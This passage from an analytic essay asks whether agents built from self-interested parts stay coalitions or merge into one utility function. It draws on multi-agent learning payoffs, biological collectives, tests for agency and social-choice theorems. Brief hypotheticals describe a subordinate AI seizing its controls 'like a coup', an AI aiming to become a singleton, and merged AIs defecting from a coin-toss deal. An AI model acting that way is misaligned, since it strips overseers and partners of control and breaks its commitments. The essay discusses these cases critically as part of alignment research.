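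Tumer and Wolpert found that learners almost always did far better when the default was close to the part's average behaviour, because this removes more noise, so doing nothing isn't always the best default.

### Learners in a crowded bar

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested three payoffs on a problem about going to a bar. Every week, each of 168 learning programs picked one of seven nights to go. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6) in total, which is highest at six visitors. Six visitors on every night would take only 42 programs, a quarter of the actual number. The highest possible weekly total was about 13.2, reached when six programs went on each of six nights and the other 132 crowded into the seventh.

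The results after 2,000 weeks of a typical run were:

| Each learner's payoff | Weekly total |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The total for the whole week | 6.01 |
| The difference payoff | 13.05 |

With equal shares, each learner did best on the emptiest night, so the crowd spread out evenly and every night was too full. Learners that received the weekly total eventually found the best arrangement, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as learners with the difference payoff. Learners that received the total also needed to know the attendance on all seven nights, whereas the difference payoff depends only on the night a learner attended.

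The best arrangement puts 132 learners on the crowded night. Their difference payoff there is almost exactly zero, but they stay because a seventh visitor on one of the good nights would lower the total by about 0.03. A person who cared about her own evening would move, because her share of a night with seven visitors would be 0.31, compared with practically nothing on the crowded night.

The experiment worked because the designers could choose what the learners wanted. Wolpert and Tumer point out that the designer controls the agents' entire "psychology", and so doesn't need auctions or other incentive-compatible procedures to make them honest. Competition authorities have less freedom, because they must add incentives to the wants people already have. Ngo's coalitions are closer to this second case, since their parts have goals before they start to bargain.

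Wolpert and Tumer's tests on simulated data networks gave similar but less clear-cut results. They compared difference payoffs with an idealised version of the standard method, in which every router knows the current cost of every path and sends its own packets along the one with the lowest cost. On a network laid out like the roads above, at the heaviest load, adding a link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under the standard method, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with difference payoffs. In the most extreme case on any network, costs were 32% higher under the standard method.

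But a version of the algorithm that knew the load on every router took over from the learners about half of the time. Without that help, the learners did only about as well as the standard method on this network, and worse on a larger one. Wolpert and Tumer blamed the very simple learning method they had used. The network tests therefore mainly show the value of taking side effects into account, and the bar experiment is better evidence that ordinary learners can use difference payoffs.

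### What the designer has to know

Someone has to define world utility before anyone can calculate a difference payoff. Tumer and Wolpert distinguish a world utility that comes with the task, such as the amount of data a network carries, from one that the designer has to construct, such as the sum of the members' utilities or the utility of the worst-off member. The choice can reverse how a system is judged. In the bar, spreading visitors evenly at 24 a night gives a very low total utility but is the best possible arrangement for the worst-off visitor.

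The designer also has to know what would have happened without each part. This is easy in the bar, where removing one visitor leaves the others where they are. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a harder case, in which "follower" agents copy the choices of "leaders". To measure a leader's effect, the designer has to remove its followers' actions as well as its own. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a version with deliberately unfavourable rewards. If the calculation for every leader omitted at least one of its two followers, the system was certain to reach the worst possible result. The researchers then added a procedure that grouped each agent with the two whose choices had been most closely correlated with its own. Systems that started with random groupings quickly corrected them and reached the best result.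 The designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which agents affect which others, but the system needs some way to detect this.

Even an exact difference payoff measures the effect of only one part's change at a time. Suppose moving a piano takes two people and is worth 10, and each person's effort costs 1. World utility is 8 if both lift, −1 if only one lifts, and 0 if neither does. When neither is lifting, each would get a difference payoff of −1 by starting alone, so neither starts. Aligned payoffs ensure that no single part gains by harming the whole, but they may leave the parts with a poor result that only a joint change could improve.

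The payoffs also don't add up to what the group produces. If both people lift the piano, each one's difference payoff is 8 − (−1) = 9, so together they get 18 for a job worth 8. At the fishing ground, the five users produce 25, but their difference payoffs total only 5. This doesn't matter for programs, whose payoffs are just numbers, but a firm that pays its staff in money has to balance its budget.

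### Cells that solve problems

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has proposed an account of how living parts, such as liver cells, come to serve a whole without a designer choosing their payoffs. He describes the body as a multi-scale competency architecture, in which every layer, from networks of molecules to cells, organs and whole animals, can solve its own problems. For example, when experimenters scramble a tadpole's face, its features rearrange themselves into a normal frog's face. A salamander's cells can regrow a lost limb and stop when it is complete.

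*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026), by Hartl, Pio-Lopez, Levin and colleagues, describes the signals and mechanisms that bind cells together as a "cognitive glue". Electrical signals between cells, for instance, help to coordinate growth long before an embryo has nerves. The bound cells form a collective that pursues goals over larger distances and longer times than any single cell can. The collective also changes the conditions its cells face, so a cell helps to build a limb simply by responding to its surroundings. Wolpert and Tumer's designer does something similar, but here the body itself sets the incentives.

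Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024), in *Evolutionary Implications of Multi-Scale Intelligence*, used a simulation to test whether capable cells make evolution easier. A grid of 64 virtual cells had 25 steps to form a Czech flag. Every cell in a grid ran the same small neural network. At each step, a cell read its own state and its neighbours' states, then adjusted its own, while random noise disturbed the result. Each genome specified the cells' starting states and the network, and an evolutionary algorithm selected the genomes that produced the most accurate flags. For comparison, the researchers switched off the network, so the genome had to specify the finished flag directly.

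In a pair of representative runs with moderate noise, the capable cells solved the problem after 428 generations, and direct encoding took 668. In a larger set of runs, direct encoding was faster without noise but failed to solve the problem within 2,000 generations at the two highest noise levels. In noisy conditions, evolution was fastest when cells carried out only a quarter or a half of the changes they proposed. The researchers suspect that cells with untrained networks destroy good starting patterns if they carry out every change.

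This is good evidence that parts which can correct errors help a whole evolve in a noisy world, but much weaker evidence about self-interested parts. The cells received no reward of their own, and selection acted only on the flag, so a cell could not leave more descendants by turning red when the flag needed white. The simulation therefore had competence at two levels but no conflict between them, much like the cooperative holons of Gerber and colleagues.

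Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes distributing work from delegating control, which the simulation might lead us to confuse. A computer can spread a task over many processors without giving them incentives, because a disconnected processor does nothing. A living cell has its own goals and can keep pursuing them outside the collective. Bennett argues that delegation makes living systems more adaptable than present-day AI, and compares it to the military practice of telling units what a commander intends and letting them depart from detailed orders. He also takes an explanation of cancer, in which cells lose contact with the information that holds the body together, and extends it to organisations and machines, arguing that a system that delegates too little can fail in similar ways. Delegation is also risky, because parts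 that can adapt may do so in ways that don't serve the whole.

### Organic alignment

Softmax, an AI company, wants to apply the lesson of multicellular life to machines. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines organic alignment as what happens when interdependent individuals come to share the goal of their group's flourishing. Liver cells and muscle cells do different daily work, but on this account they share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy.

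This goes further than Wolpert and Tumer's theory. The learners in the bar only had to pursue payoffs that tracked the weekly total, whereas Softmax wants its agents to adopt the group's goal themselves. It contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Softmax argues that hierarchy works only until the person or rules at the top are wrong, which becomes more likely as the subordinate becomes smarter. It plans to train agents together in simple game-like worlds until they can form small aligned groups, then treat those groups as larger agents that learn to align with one another. Softmax hopes to repeat this until the agents can join organically aligned groups with humans. Its mission statement sets out this research programme but reports no results.

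Emmett Shear, one of Softmax's founders, has said that organic alignment stereotypically fails like a cancer and hierarchical alignment like a coup. A cancer is a part of the body that stops serving it and multiplies at its expense, while in a coup a subordinate takes over the controls meant to restrain it. Shear accepts that organic alignment is never finished, because every agent has to keep aligning itself and can go wrong at any step. He thinks intelligence helps agents that are already close to a shared goal stay there, but that the group also needs something like an immune system for those that stray. He regards an AI trying to become a singleton as already cancerous.

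One critic replied that an immune system offers little protection if attackers have a large advantage over defenders. The critic also doubted that we can learn much about AI from the success of multicellular life. Evolution can't design anything from the top down, so its reliance on organic alignment doesn't show that hierarchical design would have worked worse. Both objections are strong. Bodies show that organic alignment is possible, but their cells are close genetic relatives and can't plan to deceive each other, and neither has to be true of a group of AI agents.

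### Incentives without a designer

In the flag simulation, selection took the place of a designer by keeping the cell behaviours that produced good flags and discarding the rest. No cell needed a representation of the flag. Natural selection can shape the incentives of real cells in a similar way, because animals with badly coordinated cells leave fewer offspring. But selection also acts among the cells inside one animal, where those that divide fastest leave the most descendants, even if they form a tumour. Selection between animals therefore has to produce bodies that can restrain selection among their own cells.

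Human economies have no selection process of comparable strength, and no one designed them as a whole. Wolpert and Tumer suggest treating a country's average output as its world utility, but they note that observers apply this measure from outside and that it is not a goal of the economy itself. Governments set some incentives through taxes and laws, but legislators and officials have payoffs of their own, which nobody outside the system sets.

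A singleton would face the same difficulty more severely. It would have no rivals, so selection between wholes could not remove it if its parts began to work against it. It would have to rely on incentives that selection or a designer had already put in place, or let its top level keep adjusting them. To do that, the top level would need to know what each part contributed, even when a part benefited from hiding this.

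## When a part has interests of its own

The four positions disagree partly because they count different things as a self-interested part. Tivy had intelligence agencies and powerful cities in mind, Levin starts from cells, and Ngo is interested in goals that can protect themselves. A waiter who gives away desserts for tips clearly has a payoff of his own, unlike a gear in Hora's watch. Most parts of minds, bodies and machines are harder to classify, and whether they count as self-interested depends on the test used.

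### Whether goals help prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use its physics, its design, or the beliefs and desires it would have if it were rational. He called the third the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can't trace its code during the game, but can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and sees the threat to its queen. By this test, a part has goals if we predict it better by treating it as though it had them.

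Almost anything counts as an agent if we can choose its goals freely. If we suppose that a stone values all outcomes equally, then anything it does fits its goals. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if it also follows different rules in at least two situations.

They also measured how well the intentional stance works for groups. In their simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed how much individual citizens gained from pollution, as a tax might, then predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one utility function. Compared with guessing that pollution would stay the same, this reduced the error by 89% when countries used the median vote, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen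 decided. So how much a group is like an agent can depend on how it makes decisions. But guessing that nothing will change is a weak alternative, and a model without goals might have predicted the votes just as well.

Kulveit applies Dennett's test to both a whole and its parts, looking for systems where it is useful to treat both as agents, such as a company and its departments. A queue at a bus stop would fail because the people in it have goals but the queue doesn't. A simple chess program would also fail, because its goal helps us predict its moves but its subroutines have no goals worth mentioning. Kulveit says he doesn't yet have a satisfactory account of what makes a group a real agent.

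His insistence on usefulness matters because we can nearly always divide an agent into subagents on paper. Lee and colleagues prove that we can choose some of the subagents in advance, however odd, and find others that combine with them to reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly. For example, someone could claim that a polite chatbot contains a subagent that loves insults, as long as they add at least two other subagents to cancel it out.

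### Whether the part would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects, and proposes using experiments to test for this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

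Their simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse time to learn this, the mouse will go left instead. It will also switch sides if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

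The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by making cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The experimenter could test the waiter the same way, by varying a dessert's cost and its effect on tips separately. If the waiter keeps giving away desserts when they cost the restaurant $10 instead of $5, but stops when they no longer increase his tips, he is responding to tips and not to the restaurant's profit.

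The result depends on what the experimenter treats as the system. A thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test. Similarly, a trained network whose connections no longer change will usually fail, while the process that trained it passes. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

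The experimenter's conclusion also depends on what they measure. If they recorded the guests' happiness but not the tips, they would conclude that the waiter wanted happy guests.

The method treats a human and a robot with the same utility function as one agent, a flaw that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. This does little harm in a dispute about clashing incentives, because two parts that want exactly the same thing have no clash to detect.

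### Awareness and shared purpose

Ngo's standard is stricter. According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, he suggested privately that a part is a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning roughly that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. This fits the coalition view, because a part can hardly hold out for better terms if it doesn't know it is negotiating. But it excludes parts that damage the whole without understanding their situation.

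In a review of Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson explains that Okasha, a philosopher of biology, lets biologists treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. Otherwise, it may make more sense to treat a gene as the agent. For example, some flowering plants carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile. Okasha says that we can't regard sterility as the plant's goal, but we can regard it as a goal of these genes, because it helps them spread.

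Wilson objected that hardly any organism would meet this condition if we applied it strictly. He thinks unity comes in degrees, and that we could just as well say that the plant tolerates its mitochondrial genes. That is true, but if a different verb is enough to make the plant seem unified, the choice of description settles little. We need to know what the genes and the plant each gain or lose.

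Even when we know that a part benefits from its behaviour, we may not know what it responds to. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses freshwater plankton that keep the light around them fairly constant by changing their depth during the day. Experimenters can confirm with artificial lights that this is their goal. But the behaviour probably evolved for another reason, such as avoiding predators, which Okasha would call its function. A misplaced lamp could presumably lead the plankton towards predators. So the benefit that explains why a part exists may differ from the goal it pursues.

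### Where the regress stops

If every agent is made of smaller agents, the coalition view has to explain where the regress ends. One answer is that agency comes in degrees. *Notes on Compositional Agency* interprets Levin as saying that there is no strict line between agents and other things, so the parts of any system are only slightly less agent-like than the system itself. Suppose we could score agency, and each level scored 10% less than the one above it. The score would never reach zero, but after enough levels, calling the parts agents would make no practical difference. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) report in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* that Levin and Dennett call their view "cognition all the way down" and describe cells as agents that help to assemble themselves into larger structures.

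The scores need not fall steadily, though, because a whole can be less of an agent than its parts. One commenter on Kulveit's post pointed out that humans are fairly good examples of agents, while mobs, corporations and countries are somewhat worse.

Ngo gives the other answer, that the lowest parts have very narrow goals, such as picking up a cup. Melanie Mitchell's program Copycat, which Millhouse and colleagues describe, has many such parts. It solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes aabbcc, what does def become?" Some of its simple agents look for groups of letters, while others look for rules, such as reversing a sequence. They work in parallel and influence one another's searches until the program settles on an answer, which no single agent chooses. A few lines of code can spot a reversed sequence, so we don't need still smaller agents to explain how one of these agents does it.

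Both answers stop the regress, but they also weaken the argument that an agent made of parts will have conflict among them. For example, the Copycat agent that looks for reversals loses nothing when the program settles on a different rule. So the presence of agents at every level doesn't imply that interests clash at every level.

Roughly, a theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues shows that the whole can be a non-trivial agent in making a decision only if at least one of the parts that produce the decision adapts, provided that the description of the whole keeps all the information behind the decision. This doesn't by itself revive the regress, because a part can adapt without having a goal, as a thermostat's setting does when someone turns the dial.

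### Whether minds have agents as parts

Another commenter on Kulveit's post objected that we gain little by calling a mind's components agents. The commenter thought a group of agents was a very poor model of a single human mind, and said the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. They expected the first AIs with general, human-like abilities to be similar, with components that differ in their capabilities and tendencies but are not much like agents. Memory and vision, for example, are different parts of a mind, and an injury can damage one and spare the other, but neither needs to have goals.

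Kulveit replied that he expects a model with parts to describe these AIs about as well as it describes a human mind. He added that his theory differs in purpose from most psychology research, because he wants to specify how an AI's values should be allowed to change. An instruction to be "honest" depends on what the AI takes the word to mean, and strong training pressure may change that meaning. He hopes a mathematical specification would hold up better as AIs become more intelligent.

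That is a good reason to want the theory, but it doesn't show that minds contain agents. Kulveit says that some people seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, whereas he tries to get his own desires to cooperate. But a person with one set of goals and poor self-control might behave in much the same way. Since he and the commenter both judge subagents by their usefulness, evidence could settle the matter if it showed that a model with subagents predicts people's choices better than an equally detailed model without them.

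### Which test the argument about incentives needs

The tests give different results for four kinds of part:

| Test | A chess program's evaluation function | A gene that biases its own inheritance | A sales department | A neuron in a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do goals help us predict it? | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Do goals help at both levels, part and whole? | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
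| Is it aware of its situation? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Would it adapt if its effects changed? | No | Only through selection | Yes | Only through training |
| Does it share the purpose of the whole? | Yes | No | Not always | Usually |

The evaluation function is a fixed formula, so we can calculate its output without mentioning goals. The gene and the neuron both adapt only through the process that shaped them. But selection can favour a gene that harms the organism, while training adjusts the neuron to improve the whole network's score.

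Tivy's argument about clashing incentives requires parts that respond to their own payoff even when the whole loses. Dennett's and Kulveit's tests are too loose to identify such parts, because a part whose behaviour we can predict very well from its goals might still always serve the whole. Ngo's test is too strict, because a gene can spread even when this harms the organism, without being aware of anything. The test by Kenton and colleagues is the most suitable, as long as the experimenter separates the part's payoff from the whole's, as with a waiter's tips and the restaurant's profit.

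In actor-critic, a common machine-learning design, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues classify them as two agents because the critic's objective is accurate prediction and the actor's is a high predicted reward. Suppose the critic correctly predicts a reward of 5 for going right and 3 for going left. An experimenter then swaps the real rewards and prevents the critic from learning. The actor keeps going right because the predicted reward is still 5, but the system now gets 3 instead of the 5 it would get by going left.

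So the actor passes the test. But when the critic is free to learn, it corrects its predictions and the actor goes left. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, for a simple version with a single decision, we can accurately describe the whole system as one agent that maximises the real reward, even though its parts have different payoffs.

A part that would follow its own payoff at the expense of the whole may never get the chance. For Tivy to be right, every powerful agent must have parts that would do this and that get the chance. On the convergence view, such parts don't survive, and on the aligned-incentives view, they need never get the chance.

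## Whether parts with different goals can merge into one utility function

A part with its own interests can still gain by giving up its independence. Soares and Wentworth argued that parts with vetoes would do better to act together on a weighted sum of their utilities. The economist John Harsanyi had reached the same formula decades earlier, with a different argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

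### Harsanyi's theorem

His theorem has three premises:

- Each member of a group maximises expected utility.
- The group also maximises expected utility.
- Whenever every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. Danan and colleagues point out in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that these premises allow negative weights. A group that wanted the opposite of what its members wanted would still be indifferent whenever they all were. To rule this out, the group must also rank one option at least as high as another whenever every member does.

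Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both of them the fruit they want and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of the right fruit either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be too. Let G be the group's utility, set to 0 when both get coconuts. Then:

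½ G(both) + ½ × 0 = ½ G(only Ann) + ½ G(only Bob)

Doubling both sides gives G(both) = G(only Ann) + G(only Bob), so the group's utility is the sum of one term for Ann's fruit and one for Bob's. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group has to rank gambles as she does, so her term is her own utility multiplied by some weight. Bob's term is likewise his own utility multiplied by some weight.

This proof assumes that the group is already a single expected utility maximiser, so it can't show that bargaining parts will become one. An argument from the Pareto frontier avoids that assumption. Suppose we plot every plan open to Alice and Bob as a point on a graph, with her expected utility on one axis and his on the other. They can always toss a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two plans, so every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. The achievable region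 therefore has no dents, and at any point on its outer edge, the frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, and no achievable plan has a higher weighted sum of expected utilities than the plan at that point. So if Alice and Bob agree on a plan that can't be improved for one without making the other worse off, a single agent maximising some weighted sum of their utilities could choose the same plan.

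### Dividing a cake

In his 2025 proposal, Ngo used the example of dividing a cake to argue that weighted sums are too inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they eat. If Alice's share is x and her weight is w, the merged agent maximises wx + (1 − w)(1 − x). This rises with x if w is above a half and falls if w is below a half. The agent therefore gives the whole cake to whoever has more weight, or treats all divisions as equally good if the weights are equal.

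The result is much less extreme if each extra bite is worth less than the one before. Suppose their utilities are the square roots of their shares. The agent now maximises w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x). At the best division, moving a crumb from Bob to Alice gains exactly as much as it loses, so w/√x = (1 − w)/√(1 − x). Squaring and rearranging gives:

x = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

| Weight on Alice | Her share with linear utilities | Her share with square-root utilities |
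|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.5 | Any | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99% |

The shape of the frontier explains the difference. Linear utilities make it a straight line, so a ruler laid against it touches either one end or the whole line. Square-root utilities make it a quarter circle, so the ruler touches it at a different point for each slope.

Ngo found all three linear outcomes unsatisfactory. Neither Alice nor Bob would agree to a merger that gave the other everything, and even a tiny incentive could sway an indifferent merged agent into giving everything to one of them. They could toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a strong reason to back out. Ngo thought the underlying problem was that a weighted sum gives the merged agent no way to respect Alice's and Bob's interests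 separately.

### Whether to take the gamble

One commenter replied that Ngo hadn't taken linear utility seriously. If Alice's utility is linear, she will accept nothing in half of all cases in return for slightly more than twice as much in the other half. So she and Bob should build an agent that is indifferent between them and gives all the cake to whichever of them it can make more cake for. Suppose their joint supplies would make 12 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob in half of all cases, and 10 for Alice or 12 for Bob in the other half. If they split the supplies evenly, each gets 5.5 cakes on average. If all the supplies go to whoever would get more cakes from them, each averages 6.

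*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay about how an AI could combine everyone's preferences, makes a related argument against adding a separate concern for equality. It argues that equality is good only because people are risk averse, and that their utility functions already include this risk aversion, as the square-root utilities do. An agent that also valued equality for its own sake might choose an outcome that everyone thinks is worse. With linear utilities, for example, it might give Alice and Bob 40% of the cake each and waste the rest, when both would rather toss a coin for the whole cake.

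Another commenter on Ngo's proposal argued that two AIs about to merge would surely want to reach the Pareto frontier, since otherwise a different merger would be better for both. To reach a point on a flat stretch of the frontier, they could toss a coin to decide which expected utility maximiser to become. They wouldn't need the coin on a curved stretch. The commenter expected realistic agents to face curved frontiers because they care about more than a single good.

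In an example from the comments on the essay about Harsanyi's theorem, one AI wants at least 90% of the universe to become paperclips, and another wants at least 90% to become staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gets its way would raise this to 50%, so both should agree to a toss. But the loser may then have a reason to break the deal, since honouring it leaves no chance of success, while fighting perhaps still gives a 30% chance. The merger works only if, before the toss, both hand over their resources to something from which neither can take them back.

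Ngo made the same objection to the cake gamble, that whoever realises no more cake is coming has a strong incentive to defect. The deal also rewards lying beforehand. If Alice could convince the merged agent that her cakes were always cheaper, she would average 11 cakes and Bob would get none. Outsiders can exploit the arrangement too. A friend of Alice's might offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and it isn't clear whether Bob's resources should then be used to feed Alice.

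He accepted that a couple could reach the frontier if one spouse became a dictator who gave full weight to the other's wishes. But few people would trust a spouse with that much power, because the dictator would gain by ignoring those wishes later. Couples, like democracies, put up with some inefficiency so that each side keeps some control. This is a strong reply for agents that can't commit to keeping such a promise, but it doesn't refute the commenters' argument for agents that can.

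The parties also have to agree on the odds. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems cover known risks, such as coin tosses, but don't extend to uncertainty. Suppose their utilities are linear again, and Alice thinks it will probably rain while Bob thinks it probably won't. Both would rather bet the whole cake on the weather than split it evenly. A merged agent that weights them equally gets one cake's worth of utility either way, so it is indifferent even though both its members prefer the bet. Critch's bets would satisfy them both, but they shift weight towards whoever predicted the weather better, so the weights are no longer fixed. A commenter on the Harsanyi essay suggested that a very capable AI could instead act on what its members would want if they shared its better estimates. Alice and Bob would then agree about the rain and would no longer both want the bet.

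### A couple's compromise

Ngo's complaint about fairness is an objection to the independence axiom, one of the four axioms behind expected utility. Under this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better. This is why an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial, although Thornley and Wentworth argued about one of them, completeness.

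In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Scott Garrabrant rejects independence, one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. His example is a married couple choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and, since Bob will probably do so well, to Atlanta if he doesn't. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, yet they prefer "probably California, otherwise Atlanta" to "probably California, otherwise Boston", which violates independence.

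Garrabrant's alternative is to maximise a geometric average of the members' expected utilities. For two people with equal say, this means choosing the option with the highest product. Suppose California is worth 3 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and the other values are as follows:

| | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Boston | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 3 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 26.4 |
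| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 3.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 27.9 |

The sum favours Boston with or without California. The product switches to Atlanta once California is possible.

The standard defence of independence is that anyone who violates it can be exploited. Once the couple learn that Bob didn't get the job, they again have to choose between Atlanta and Boston, so a trickster should be able to charge them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they wouldn't pay, because they still take into account the good luck Bob might have had and stick to the policy they agreed on. He thinks they could reasonably act the same way even if they had never discussed what to do if Bob didn't get the job, since they can work out what they would have agreed.

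One commenter replied that the couple have an ordinary utility function if we describe the outcomes more fully. "Atlanta, after Bob had a good chance of California" can have a different value from plain "Atlanta". This preserves the axiom but makes it rule out very little, because almost any pattern of choices satisfies it if the outcomes include enough history. Another commenter thought the couple should move to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice. In the table's units, Bob gains 3 from Boston and Alice loses 2, so a payment worth 2.5 would leave both better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximise the sum of their utilities if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, but he had chosen a big life decision as his example because compensation might not be possible.

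Judging by the numbers, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. For small changes, maximising the product of expected utilities is like maximising a weighted sum in which each person's weight is inversely proportional to their expected utility. When California is impossible, the couple in effect give Alice 57% of the weight. The chance of California makes Bob much better off, so her weight rises to 71%. Atlanta beats Boston whenever her weight is above 60%. If the couple keep it at 71% after the job falls through, they behave from then on as an expected utility maximiser, and no trickster can sell them a switch to Boston.

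The dispute is therefore largely about when the parties set the weights. If they could foresee every option, they could bargain once, fix the weights and merge. Ngo doubts that realistic parties can do this, because they would have to agree in advance on what to do in situations they haven't imagined. He thinks they could more practically bargain over a way of making decisions, such as the markets, auctions and votes he suggests. Parties that renegotiate the weights whenever a new option appears are still a coalition, even if they act sensibly between negotiations.

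### When only the parts know what they want

A merged agent also has to find out what its members want. Suppose it gives Alice and Bob equal weight, and both have square-root utilities. If Alice claims that every amount of cake is worth 1.5 times its real value to her, the agent in effect raises her weight from 0.5 to 0.6, and she gets 69% of the cake. Two theorems limit how well any procedure can prevent this kind of misreporting.

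Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the first of these theorems in the 1970s. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) states it for voting rules that pick a single winner from three or more options without using chance, and under which every option can win. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship.

Suppose seven parts of a person vote on how to spend an evening, and the option with the most votes wins. Three want to run, two want to read, and two want to watch television but would rather read than run. Running wins if they all vote honestly. But if the two that prefer television vote for reading, reading wins by four votes to three, so those two do better by misreporting their first choice.

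The theorem applies only when there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order. With two options, an ordinary majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. If the parts disagree only about a quantity, such as how many hours to work, the agent can take the median. When three parts want four, six and nine hours, the median is six. The part that wants nine gains nothing by asking for twelve, because the median is still six, and the same is true if the part that wants four asks for none.

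Using chance also helps prevent lying, but not much. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that set probabilities instead of naming a winner. He found that such a rule ensures voters can never gain by lying only if it is a lottery over very simple rules, each of which either depends on one voter or can pick only from a fixed pair of options. The random ballot is one such lottery.

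The other theorem is about trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with one indivisible object and a buyer who may want it. They assumed that:

- each person knows only their own value for the object
- the two values are independent, the ranges of possible values overlap, and any value within each range is possible
- an extra dollar is always worth the same to both
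- either person can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it
- no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. This result covers every form of haggling, because a mediator could ask both sides for their true values and then haggle for each of them as they would have themselves. If either side could gain by lying to the mediator, its original strategy wasn't the best available.

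For example, suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for $25 plus two-thirds of his value, and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two-thirds of hers. A seller who values the object at $40 asks for $51.67. A buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade, although a trade would create $20 of value. They trade only if her value is at least $25 higher than his. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better on average in this case. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least $16.67 on average, which is as much as the trades would gain the buyer and seller on average.

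Only 56% of the worthwhile trades take place, but the pair still get 84% of the possible value because the missed trades are those with the least to gain. Even a fixed price of $50, which gives neither side a reason to lie, would get them 75%. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that private information destroys at most half of the gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's. So the theorem gives a reason to expect some waste between parts with private information, but not Tivy's fragmentation.

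### When the limits lapse inside one agent

Several of these conditions may not hold for the parts of a single agent. Parts of a mind usually can't leave, like the members of a Portuguese man o' war. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures that encourage honesty among people who must take part even when they expect to lose.

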